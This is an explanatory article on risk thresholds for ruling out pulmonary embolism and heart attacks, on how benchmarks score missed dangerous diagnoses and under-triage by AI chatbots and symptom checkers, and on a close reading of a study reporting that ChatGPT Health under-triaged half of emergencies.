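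A hypothetical 56-year-old man has a sharp pain on the right side of his chest. His pulse is 84, his oxygen is 97%, his legs look normal, and his doctor suspects a strained muscle. His Wells score is zero. He fails PERC only because of his age, so he has a D-dimer test, and the result is 800. He needs a scan under the age-adjusted limit of 560, but can go home under the YEARS limit of 1,000. Creager and colleagues consider either method reasonable. If he were 46, he would pass PERC and need neither the blood test nor a scan. If he had the swollen calf and recent operation of the woman in the earlier example, and his doctor thought embolism the most likely cause, he would score 7.5 and need a scan regardless of his D-dimer result.

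### How often the rules fail

Validation studies followed patients after the rules had cleared them. To validate PERC, Kline, Courtney and colleagues enrolled 8,138 patients at 13 emergency departments and counted clots and deaths over 45 days (*Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, 2008). Roy, Moumneh and colleagues review the D-dimer studies, which followed patients for about three months (*How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*, 2023). Those studies include PEGeD, a scheme similar to YEARS that sets the D-dimer limit by the Wells score.

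| Rule | Patients cleared | Later clots | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERC, with low suspicion | 1,666 | 16 (including one death from any cause) | 1.0% |
| Age-adjusted D-dimer, results above 500 only | 331 | 1 | 0.3% |
| YEARS, all three answers no | 1,302 | 6 | 0.5% |
| PEGeD | 1,863 | 1 | 0.05% |

All four are below 2%. PERC's miss rate was 2.6%, higher than its failure rate. It cleared only 21.9% of the patients who had no clot (its specificity).

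The safety of the higher D-dimer limit depends on the questions asked with it. Saad, Raye and Manners (2026), in *Retrospective Single‐Centre Evaluation of Alternative D‐Dimer Thresholds*, applied a limit of 1,000 to 291 scanned patients aged 50 or over, with no record of how likely a clot had seemed beforehand. That limit would have avoided 46.7% of the scans but missed three of the 34 clots. The age-adjusted limit would have avoided 21.7% and missed none.

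The rules also perform differently in different healthcare settings. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) pooled the records of 35,248 patients from 23 studies. PERC combined with a Wells score of 4 or less had a failure rate of 1.12% among patients who came to emergency departments without a referral, but 6.01% among those another doctor had referred. About 7% of the first group had a clot, against 20% of the referred patients. This difference in prevalence explains part of the gap in failure rates. With the sensitivity and specificity that Kline and colleagues found, PERC's failure rate would be 0.9% at a prevalence of 7% and 2.9% at 20%. The rest of the gap probably reflects the kind of patient doctors refer.

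The miss rate for YEARS was also slightly above the threshold in referred patients, at 2.10%. Geersing and colleagues suspect that some of the extra misses were small, harmless clots that the original YEARS study would not have found because it scanned fewer people.

### Targets for acute coronary syndrome

For suspected heart attacks, the usual target is the share of discharged patients who have a major adverse cardiac event (death, heart attack and, in many studies, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart) within 30 days. Several surveys, including *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013), have asked doctors what rate they would accept. Experienced emergency physicians at two Boston hospitals gave answers between 1% and 5%, and a narrow majority chose 1% to 2%, according to MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain*. The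 American College of Emergency Physicians recommended the same range in 2018, as Grock, Celedon and Hsiao noted in a letter to a medical journal.

That letter responded to *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed clinicians at a conference shortly before the policy came out. Most were uneasy about discharging even very low-risk patients.

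The HEART score is a common way to find patients who can safely leave. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, and a total of 0 to 3 generally counts as low risk. The HEART Pathway adds a second troponin test after three hours. The cut-off may be slightly too high. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* (Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) found a raised event rate among patients who scored exactly 3, though at only one hospital.

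High-sensitivity troponin tests detect much smaller amounts of the protein and can clear many patients quickly. *Adoption of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin for risk stratification of patients* covers 137,881 people with a possible heart attack. Troponin was below 5 nanograms per litre in 60,707 of them (44%). Of these, 74 (0.1%) were having a heart attack at the time, and 277 (0.5%) died or had a heart attack within 30 days, which is well within the 1% to 2% target. Even so, the share of these low-risk patients that hospitals discharged directly from the emergency department ranged from 26.8% to 93.5%, so doctors with the same test result do not share a threshold.

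These percentages also depend on which outcome is counted. In *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, a 2026 study of 1,000 emergency patients with chest pain, 72 patients had a major cardiac event, but for seven of them the event was a procedure performed without an acute coronary syndrome. An event rate of 1% therefore does not mean that doctors missed a heart attack in 1% of patients. In *Time to Move On*, Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (2019) call for a different outcome measure.

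### Why not aim for zero?

A threshold of zero would require an infinite W, and no available test could meet it. Geersing and colleagues report that 1.2% of patients with a normal CT scan have a clot within the next three months, as do 6.3% of those who were at high risk before the scan. Some risk also remains after patients are checked for heart disease. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* covered 12,853 emergency visits that ended in discharge after a short observation. A major cardiac event followed 25 of them (0.20%) within 30 days. Seven of these events were heart attacks of the type usually caused by a fully blocked artery. They occurred 3 to 29 days after discharge with new changes on the ECG, so the disease had probably progressed since the visit.

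Testing more people for a dangerous disease also causes harm. Roy and colleagues report that the number of patients scanned for pulmonary embolism has increased tenfold in recent decades, while the share of investigated patients who have one has fallen from about 25% to 5%. In the United States, the rate of diagnosed embolism rose by 80% between 1999 and 2006. Deaths from embolism kept falling, but more slowly than before, and complications of anticoagulant treatment rose by 71%. The most likely explanation is that better scanners find small clots at the edges of the lungs, some of which need no treatment. A scan also exposes the breasts to radiation, which could raise a 20-year-old woman's risk of breast cancer by up to 0.4%.

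According to Freund and colleagues, David Newman and David Schriger estimated in 2011 that testing 10,000 patients whom PERC had cleared would find 30 more embolisms and cause 73 serious complications, 36 of them fatal. These figures are very uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 69 deaths. Kidney failure from the dye used in the scan accounts for 50 of the 73 complications, but Roy and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis that found no significant difference in kidney failure between scans with and without dye. Without the kidney cases, testing would cause about 22 bleeds and cancers while finding 30 clots. That still doesn't favour testing everyone, particularly if many of the clots are small, but the balance is much closer than in the original estimate. If scans are safer than doctors believed in 2004, the 1.8% threshold should be lower.

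Some doctors instead think their colleagues suspect embolism too rarely. According to *Time to diagnostic certainty for saddle pulmonary embolism in hospitalized patients*, autopsy studies found that doctors had missed 55% to 70% of embolisms before death. Both complaints can be true, because a doctor can scan too many anxious 30-year-olds and still overlook a clot in an older patient whose breathlessness looks like heart failure. Lowering the threshold for everyone would mostly add scans among the first group. PERC helps doctors avoid such scans. In a French trial that Roy and colleagues describe, it cut the use of CT from 23% to 13% of low-risk patients without a loss of safety.

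The value of W is also a judgement, and patients may not share their doctors' view. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold depends on how much weight individual clinicians and informed patients give each harm, and that there is no agreed best way to measure this. Doctors also have a legal reason to set W high, since a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary scan rarely does. Kline and colleagues list fear of malpractice claims among the likely causes of over-testing. A patient who would lose a day's wages or has had a bad reaction to a scan might set W at 20, which gives a threshold of 4.8%. Someone whose sister died of an embolism might set it at 200, which gives 0.5%. Neither is making a mistake, but a system that serves millions of people needs a default, and whoever chooses it should state the value of W openly.

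### Do these thresholds work on a phone?

The formula also applies to an app, because the action doesn't have to be a treatment. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the same model to explain when family doctors refer patients. The hospital numbers apply much less well to an app.

The accepted failure rate is the most misleading of them. When a disease is rare, the failure rate means little without the miss rate, because an app can stay within the limit while missing every case. Among the 10,000 people with chest pain in the earlier example, 100 had an embolism. An app that sent all of them home would have a failure rate of 1%, which is within the 2% limit, and a miss rate of 100%. The target for heart attacks has the same problem. Acute coronary syndrome affects as few as 1.5% of patients who see a general practitioner about chest pain, so sending everyone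 home could come close to meeting the 1% to 2% standard. The same policy would far exceed that standard among patients taken to hospital by ambulance. *Prehospital risk stratification in patients with chest pain* reported that 10.2% of these patients died or had a heart attack within three days.

The rules also need information that an app lacks. Users can answer six of the eight PERC questions, though they may judge a swollen calf less reliably than a doctor would, and a watch may supply the pulse. Few people can measure their blood oxygen accurately. Two of the five parts of the HEART score are an ECG and a troponin test. PERC, Wells and YEARS also include a doctor's opinion of how likely an embolism is, which helps predict who has one. In the study by Kline and colleagues, 3.0% of patients whose doctor had put the chance below 15% had a clot, compared with 31.1% of those whose doctor had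 put it above 40%. Every patient in that study had already seen a doctor who was worried enough to order a test. Nobody has shown that a PERC-style checklist works for everyone who reports chest pain to an app.

The ratio W changes too, because both harms differ from those in a hospital. An unnecessary referral means a journey, a wait and perhaps a blood test, and only some of the people referred go on to a scan. A miss by an app may also do less harm than a miss by a hospital, since a person who gets worse at home can still seek help. If a needless referral does a quarter of the harm of a needless hospital work-up, and wrong advice to stay at home does half the harm of a wrong discharge, W doubles from 49 to 98 and the threshold falls from 2% to about 1%, though other plausible guesses would raise the threshold.

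A hospital test usually looks for one disease, but a single visit to an emergency department can address several, so an app must also add up the chances of the dangerous ones. Suppose each miss is 49 times as bad as a needless referral, which puts the threshold for referral at 2%. A user has a 0.8% chance of an embolism, 0.8% of an acute coronary syndrome, 0.5% of a collapsed lung and 0.1% of an aortic dissection. Each is below 2%, so a program that checked them one at a time would advise staying at home. The total is 2.2%, so the user should go to the emergency department.

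Before adopting any threshold, a developer would therefore have to estimate afresh:

- how often each dangerous disease occurs among the app's own users, given the answers they type
- how reliably people report the signs that a doctor would otherwise check
- how much harm an unnecessary referral does, including the tests that follow it
- how much harm a delay does, given how soon people seek help when they get worse

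## How are missed dangerous diagnoses scored and weighted?

Anyone who tests triage software has to decide what counts as a miss and how many false alarms one miss is worth. For a yes-or-no decision about a single disease, the weight W in the threshold formula sets that number. But symptom checkers and chatbots return lists of diseases and several levels of urgency, so they can leave a disease out, rank it too low or send the patient to hospital a day late. Each score counts only some of these errors, so a program can look safe on one score and dangerous on another.

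### Counting dangerous diagnoses on a list

The simplest score for a list is the share of cannot-miss diagnoses that it includes:

inclusion = cannot-miss diagnoses on the program's list / all cannot-miss diagnoses for that case

Suppose clinicians decide that a patient's chest pain could be a heart attack, an aortic dissection, a pulmonary embolism or a collapsed lung. A program that lists the first three has an inclusion score of 75%. The score doesn't depend on which disease the patient turns out to have, so it avoids the main fault of top-five accuracy.

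Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues applied this score to o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model since replaced by newer ones, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024, published in *Science* in 2026). They used 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case unfolds in four stages, from the first complaint to the test results, and the model wrote out its reasoning at every stage. Two doctors marked these 80 answers out of 10 for how well they set out the reasoning. The model got full marks on 78. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 got full marks on 47, senior doctors on 28 and doctors in training on 16.

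The model's lead largely disappeared when the researchers counted cannot-miss diagnoses. They scored only the first stage, when the least information is available, against a reference list from the earlier study that three doctors had checked. Two of the 20 cases had no cannot-miss diagnosis. In the other 18, the median proportion of these diagnoses that the model included was 0.92 (interquartile range 0.62 to 1.0), not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or either group of doctors.

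The two results are compatible, because an answer can be well reasoned on six diagnoses and omit a seventh. The median also makes the model look a little better than it is. A value of 0.92 is about halfway between five out of six and six out of six, so around half of the lists were probably complete. But in the worst quarter of cases, the model left out more than a third of the dangerous diagnoses. With 18 cases, the comparison could have detected only a large difference, so it doesn't show that the model and the doctors are equally good.

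### Why long lists score well

Inclusion doesn't penalize extra entries. A program could add the same dozen dangerous diseases to every answer about chest pain and score close to 100% without using any other information about the patient. Users would see aortic dissection on the list even when they only had a bruised rib, and would soon ignore it.

The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that other scores in the study by Brodeur and colleagues have the same weakness. The main test of diagnosis gave full credit for the right disease anywhere on the list, and the prompt set no limit on the list's length. On 101 of the test's cases, o1-preview put the right disease first 66.3% of the time and in its first ten 81.2% of the time. One question about managing a patient with weight loss offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted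 none for a wrong test. In another case, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and its plan still scored one step below the top mark.

This criticism is sound for the management questions, where a doctor who writes a short, focused answer cannot collect many points. It is less convincing for the cannot-miss result, which allenlimd treats as a test of focused judgement. Scoring by inclusion also rewards long lists, so a model that merely wrote more than the doctors should have beaten them, yet it had no clear advantage. Either list length affects scores less than the criticism suggests, or 18 cases were too few to show the effect.

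Testers can limit padding by capping the list at, for example, five entries. They can also give credit for a dangerous disease only if the program's advice takes account of it, so a program that names a clot but tells the patient to wait would get no credit for the clot.

### Scoring what a program rules out

Another remedy is to give credit for the dangerous diseases that a program rightly leaves off. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, did this for programs that learn which questions to ask by reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. They compared the program's list with a reference list of the diseases that fit the patient's symptoms and history, and looked only at diseases they classed as severe:

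- Rule-in rate = severe diseases on both lists / severe diseases on the reference list
- Rule-out rate = severe diseases on neither list / severe diseases not on the reference list

They combined the two with the harmonic mean:

score = 2 × rule-in × rule-out / (rule-in + rule-out)

If either rate is zero, the score is zero. A program therefore gains nothing by listing every severe disease.

The patients came from a synthetic dataset that Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) describe in a separate paper, *DDXPlus*. The dataset contains about 1.3 million simulated people with 49 diseases that cause a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. One simulated patient is a 79-year-old woman with stabbing chest pain at rest. In the simulation she has a collapsed lung, but her reference list of seven diseases puts it last, at 6%. Unstable angina is first at 26%, and a possible heart attack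 has 16%.

Suppose that 13 of the 49 diseases are severe, and that unstable angina, heart attack and collapsed lung are the only severe ones on her reference list. Three programs might score as follows:

| Severe diseases on the program's list | Rule-in | Rule-out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung only | 1 of 3 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| All 13 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| The right three and two others | 3 of 3 | 8 of 10 | 89% |

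The first program named the disease she has, so it would score 100% on an accuracy test. It scores only 50% here because her answers didn't rule out a heart attack.

Real programs showed the same pattern. Fansi Tchango and colleagues tested five programs built to name a single disease. Four of them put the right disease first for 97% to 99% of patients but scored only about 11% on severe diseases. When the researchers trained four of the five designs on whole reference lists instead, their scores on severe diseases rose to between 65% and 74%. A special reward for ruling out severe diseases added less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on the lists.

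The 11% figure exaggerates the problem in one respect, because if a program could identify the disease from symptoms alone 99% of the time, its users would have little need for a list of alternatives. But that accuracy is possible only because a formula generated the patients' symptoms. With real patients the alternatives matter, and a program that usually named only one disease would be dangerous.

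A more serious weakness is that a commercial rule-based program produced the reference lists, so the score measures agreement with that program even where it overlooks a dangerous disease. The score also weights the two rates equally. A program that rules in 50% of severe diseases and rules out 90% scores 64%, the same as one that rules in 90% and rules out 50%. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the second program should score higher.

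### How many levels too low?

The most direct measure of a program's advice is emergency sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that the program rates as emergencies. It treats every wrong rating of an emergency as equally bad. Severe under-triage is narrower and counts only ratings at least two levels too low.

Zhou and Li's test of patient messages shows how much the choice matters. The test had four levels of care: self-care, a routine visit, review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. The table covers the test's 26 emergencies. The researchers included the word-count classifier, a simple statistical model, for comparison with the language models.

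| System | Rated too low | Two or more levels too low |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 (35%) | 0 |
| Word-count classifier | 9 (35%) | 7 (27%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (38%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 (58%) | 0 |

Haiku and the word-count classifier both have an emergency sensitivity of 65%, but the classifier assigned seven emergencies to a routine visit or self-care, and Haiku assigned none. Measuring severe under-triage reveals this difference but misses shorter delays. Llama had no severe under-triage, although it would have had 15 of the 26 people with emergencies wait a day or two.

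Cumulative under-triage is the share of cases that a program rates at least k levels too low. It is reported for k = 1, then 2, and so on, which avoids having to choose a single cutoff. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) uses it to compare language models on triage conversations built from hospital records. The two columns of the table show the results for k = 1 and k = 2. The word-count classifier does better than Llama in the first column but worse in the second, so either column alone would give an incomplete comparison.

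A gap of one level can also mean very different delays. A patient placed at the second most urgent of five levels should still be near the front of the queue, while one placed at the third may wait for hours. Both configurations in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* under-triaged most of the patients at the most urgent level (67.1% and 85.1%), but the first was wrong by two or more levels for only 1.9% of them and the second for 45.1%. Comparing only the under-triage rates therefore greatly understates the danger of the second configuration.

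In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, by contrast, one level separated immediate help from an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. All 23 under-triaged emergency responses were too low by that one level. Severe under-triage was therefore zero, but two days is a long time for someone who can no longer keep themselves safe. A better measure would compare how long the advice would have the patient wait with how long the condition allows.

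*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* also reports "acceptable accuracy", which counts an answer as correct if it is the right level or one level too urgent. On this measure, the first configuration's score rose from 57.5% to 86.1% and the second's from 42.8% to 67.2%. Because the measure never counts under-triage as correct, it is safer than one that accepts any answer within one level. However, it accepts the first level for every emergency patient who belongs at the second, which would be expensive if a hospital triaged that way.

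### When "refer today" counts as safe

A score that counts under-triage by one level as safe can give a dangerous program a perfect result. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) used 200 invented fever cases based on the statistics of 1,200 visits to Nigerian primary health centres. Of the 200 patients, 100 need referral to hospital within the hour, 60 need it the same day, and 40 can be treated at the centre. The "safety score" was the share of the 100 emergencies that a model did not keep at the centre, so "refer today" counted as safe for a patient with bacterial meningitis.

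All six models scored 100% for safety, including two that hardly ever gave an answer the scoring program could read and had accuracies of 1.0% and 0.5%. An unreadable answer does not count as an instruction to stay at the centre, so it did not lower the safety score.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) added a strict score that accepts only "refer now" for an emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still scored 100%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 100% to 23% because it had rated 77 of the 100 emergencies as "refer today". Some of those patients might have reached hospital in time, but meningitis and sepsis can kill within hours.

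### Putting a cost on each error

A cost matrix replaces the choice between strict and lenient scores with a number for every combination of need and advice. Gabriel and Olawuyi proposed this one for a typical Nigerian health centre:

| The patient needs | "Treat here" | "Refer today" | "Refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at the centre | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Referral today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Referral now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

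The penalty is 20 for keeping an emergency at the centre, 8 for referring it later the same day, and 3 for an unnecessary emergency referral. The expected penalty is the average over all patients, and lower is better.

The published counts give only a range for each model's penalty, because the paper doesn't separate two kinds of unnecessary referral. It reports how many patients each model referred who could have stayed at the centre, but not how many of them it referred "today" (penalty 1) and how many "now" (penalty 3).

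| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred "today" (8 each) | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Same-day cases kept at the centre (5 each) | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Same-day cases referred "now" (2 each) | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| Needless referrals (1 or 3 each) | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 63% | 68% | 46% |
| Cost per patient | 0.71–0.90 | 0.91–1.00 | 3.8 |

Claude's errors on same-day cases add up to 4 × 5 + 51 × 2 = 122 penalty points. Its 19 needless referrals add between 19 and 57. Dividing the total by 200 patients gives 0.71 to 0.90 points per patient.

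Llama 3.3 70B is more accurate than Claude but has a higher penalty, because it kept 21 patients at the centre who needed a hospital that day, compared with four for Claude. Most of Claude's errors sent people to hospital sooner than necessary, which has a smaller penalty in the matrix. Referring everyone immediately would give an average penalty of (60 × 2 + 40 × 3) / 200 = 1.2 per patient. Both larger models have lower penalties than this, but Llama 3.1 8B has a much higher one, so by this measure a health centre would do better to refer everyone than to use Llama 3.1 8B.

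The paper prints different cost totals, which do not follow from its own matrix, and some of its labels for types of failure do not fit its definitions. The counts are consistent with the accuracy figures. The authors have a stake in the subject because they run Iyawo, a triage platform in Nigerian health centres, which Gabriel and colleagues disclose uses Claude Sonnet. One author set the correct answers for all 200 cases without a panel of doctors. Llama 3.3 70B scored 43% on these cases in the first version and 68% in the second, which used a different prompt and a more flexible program for reading the answers, so the accuracies depend on the test setup as well as the model.

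The ranking of the two larger models also depends on the weights. If the nearest hospital is full, sending people there needlessly does more harm. If all penalties for over-referral were four times as high, Llama 3.3 70B, the more accurate model, would be the better choice, with a penalty of 2.1 to 2.4 per patient compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for Claude.

A change in the mix of patients can upset the ranking too. Half of the benchmark's patients are emergencies, far more than most clinics see. Suppose that 2% of a clinic's patients need referral now, 18% need referral today and 80% can stay, and that each model makes errors at the same rate within each group. Under the original matrix, Llama 3.1 8B would become the cheapest:

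| Model | Cost per patient in this clinic |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60–0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70–1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75–1.51 |

The model that delays 77% of emergencies has the lowest expected cost because emergencies are rare here and each delay has a weight of only 8. With a weight of 50, its expected cost would rise to between 1.2 and 1.3, higher than that of Llama 3.3 70B. A weight that seems reasonable in a test with many emergencies may therefore be too small for everyday use, and reports of expected cost should always include the strict emergency sensitivity.

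### Weighing omissions against harmful advice

Advice can do harm by leaving something out or by recommending something dangerous, and a cost matrix for triage levels captures only part of each kind of harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores both. It uses 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, each with ten variants that should not change the answer. The researchers listed possible actions for every case, both good and bad, 4,249 in total.

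Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. It is an error to omit an action rated 7 to 9 (appropriate) or to recommend one rated 1 to 3 (inappropriate). Errors are mild for ratings of 3 or 7, moderate for 2 or 8, and severe for 1 or 9. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

The benchmark gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24, and uses them in two measures:

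- Weighted recall = weight of the appropriate actions that the answer includes / weight of all appropriate actions
- Weighted precision = weight of the appropriate actions that the answer includes / weight of all listed actions that the answer includes

Recall falls when an answer omits something important, and precision falls when it recommends something harmful. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is the overall score. (An action that an answer only partly covers gets half credit, and actions with ratings of 4 to 6 carry a reduced weight.)

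Suppose the family doctor of the woman with the swollen calf asks for advice. The appropriate actions are to send her to the emergency department today (weight 24), ask about earlier clots (8), suggest a painkiller (1) and book a follow-up visit (1). The first answer includes all of these except the emergency department. The second includes the emergency department but omits the other three actions and adds an antibiotic she doesn't need (8).

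| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 100% | 29% | 45% | 86% |
| Second answer | 75% | 71% | 73% | 33% |

Without weights, the answer that leaves her at home with a clot wins easily. With them, the second answer wins despite the antibiotic.

The current version of the benchmark reports on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before they answer. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system was better than no advice, but its rate was two thirds of the rate for inaction. In the other 63% of cases, no omission could have counted as severe, so the 24.6% figure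 understates how often that system failed in cases where doing nothing could have caused severe harm.

For triage, the most useful finding is that most errors were omissions, because a reviewer looking for bad advice tends to overlook what an answer leaves out. The grading method may account for some of these omissions, however. The grader is a language model that agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with each other, but it often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a system might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked. The cases were also mostly non-urgent outpatient problems described by doctors, so the rates do not carry over to members of the public describing chest pain to a chatbot.

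Precision only partly solves the problem of long answers, because it penalises harmful extra recommendations but not those that match nothing on the list. The researchers therefore also tried a penalty for length, which hardly changed the ranking of the models.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 by trying many combinations and taking the lowest weights at which small changes barely affected the ranking. This is a sensible way to build a stable league table, but the weights are not based on any estimate of how much worse a severe harm is than a mild one, so 24 is not necessarily the right number for a hospital or a patient. The doctors also rated only medical harm to the patient, so a needless trip to a crowded emergency department counts for little, regardless of its effect on the other people waiting there.

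### Who should choose the weights?

A weight combines a fact with a value judgement. Clinicians and researchers should estimate how many more people die if treatment for a heart attack starts six hours late, but everyone who bears the consequences should help decide how many unnecessary hospital visits are worth accepting to prevent one such death. The patient bears most of the harm of a miss, while a false alarm harms both the patient, who loses a day, and strangers in the same queue. Emergency doctors alone, or app users alone, would see only some of these harms.

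The health service that will receive the referrals is well placed to set the weights, together with patients and clinicians, because it knows whether its hospitals have room. Gabriel and Olawuyi make a similar point with two alternative matrices. One, for places where referral is easy, raises the penalty for keeping an emergency at the centre from 20 to 50. The other, for places where hospitals are nearly full, raises the penalty for a needless emergency referral from 3 to 8. They call all of these numbers illustrative.

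Developers should not set the weights for tests of their own products, and nobody should set them after seeing the results. Under the original matrix, the model with the lowest weighted penalty in IyawoBench belongs to the family that the authors' own platform uses. Nothing suggests that they chose the matrix for that reason, but readers cannot check. Publishing the weights before the test would remove this doubt.

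Even a fair process will not produce a single number that everyone accepts. Testers can deal with this by reporting results over a range of weights. Net benefit, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed for this purpose in 2006, is a convenient way to do so:

net benefit = (dangerous cases caught − false alarms / W) / number of patients

Net benefit is the number of dangerous cases a system catches, minus one for every W false alarms. At W = 49, for example, 49 false alarms cancel out one case caught. Advising everyone to stay at home has a net benefit of zero, so a system with a negative net benefit is worse than no system.

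The 10,000 people with chest pain in the earlier example included 300 with a dangerous condition. System B caught 285 of them and caused 1,940 false alarms. System C sent everyone to hospital. Suppose a new System D catches 270 and causes only 776 false alarms. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 people, with the action threshold that corresponds to each W:

| W (threshold) | System B | System C | System D |
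|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (17%) | −103 | −1,640 | 115 |
| 20 (4.8%) | 188 | −185 | 231 |
| 49 (2%) | 245 | 102 | 254 |
| 200 (0.5%) | 275 | 252 | 266 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 283 | 290 | 269 |

At W = 49, System D scores the same as a system that caught 254 dangerous cases with no false alarms. The figures assume that each system gives the same answers at every W. A program that outputs probabilities could lower its cut-off as W rises, and a tester would then recount its alarms for each row. The calculation also uses the same W for every dangerous condition, so a careful test would repeat it for each disease.

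In the table, sending everyone to hospital is the best policy only if a miss is more than 517 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would weight a miss that heavily. The choice between B and D is closer. B catches 15 more dangerous cases but raises 1,164 more false alarms, or about 78 for each extra case caught. A health service choosing between them only needs to agree on whether W is above or below 78, not on its exact value.

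## Did ChatGPT Health really miss half of emergencies?

In February 2026, researchers reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, had under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure is accurate, but it comes from two patients' stories. The tool nearly always under-triaged one, an asthma attack, and usually got the other right. The figure leaves out four other emergencies, on which the tool made no mistakes. When a second group of researchers gave the same two stories to other models, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how the models had to answer.

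### How the study worked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results, pulse and oxygen level. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, and by adding or leaving out an obstacle to care (such as poor insurance) and a remark that might sway the tool (such as a friend's reassurance). That gave 30 × 2 × 16 = 960 responses.

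The tool had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians who co-wrote the study independently set the correct level. They agreed closely (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though it probably helped that they all used guidelines one of them had collected. They chose a single correct level for 15 scenarios, which are the ones in the table, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other 15.

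| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the tool tends to choose the middle of the scale, perhaps because its training data contain few cases at the extremes. Their evidence comes from few scenarios at either end. One of the four home-care cases was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, for whom the tool recommended a doctor's visit in 31 of 32 responses, which many patients would consider good advice.

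### Two stories behind one figure

All 64 emergency responses concern either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis. The tool under-triaged the asthma attack 88% of the time and diabetic ketoacidosis 16% of the time, so the 52% average is far from the rate for either condition.

After the journal's reviewers noticed how few emergencies there were, the researchers added the textbook cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and the tool handled them all correctly. They ran these 128 tests on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, possibly on a different build of the model. One reviewer then said the tool seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The same reviewer objected that the 960 responses made the test look larger than it was, because most variations hardly changed the answers.

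The researchers kept the added cases out of the headline figure. That is defensible, since they chose them after seeing the first results, but a reader of the abstract cannot tell that the 52% covers only two scenarios. Other reasonable ways of defining an emergency give very different figures:

| Responses counted as emergencies | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis (as published) | 33 of 64 (52%) |
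| The same, without the symptoms-only asthma cases | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Ketoacidosis only | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Ketoacidosis and the four textbook emergencies | 5 of 160 (3%) |
| Asthma, ketoacidosis and 12 borderline scenarios | about 314 of 448 (70%) |

The borderline scenarios in the last row include suspected appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a possible clot in the leg. The physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the tool chose the slower option 73% of the time. Sending all of these patients to the emergency department would be too strict, but with a more cautious panel, the reported miss rate could have been much higher.

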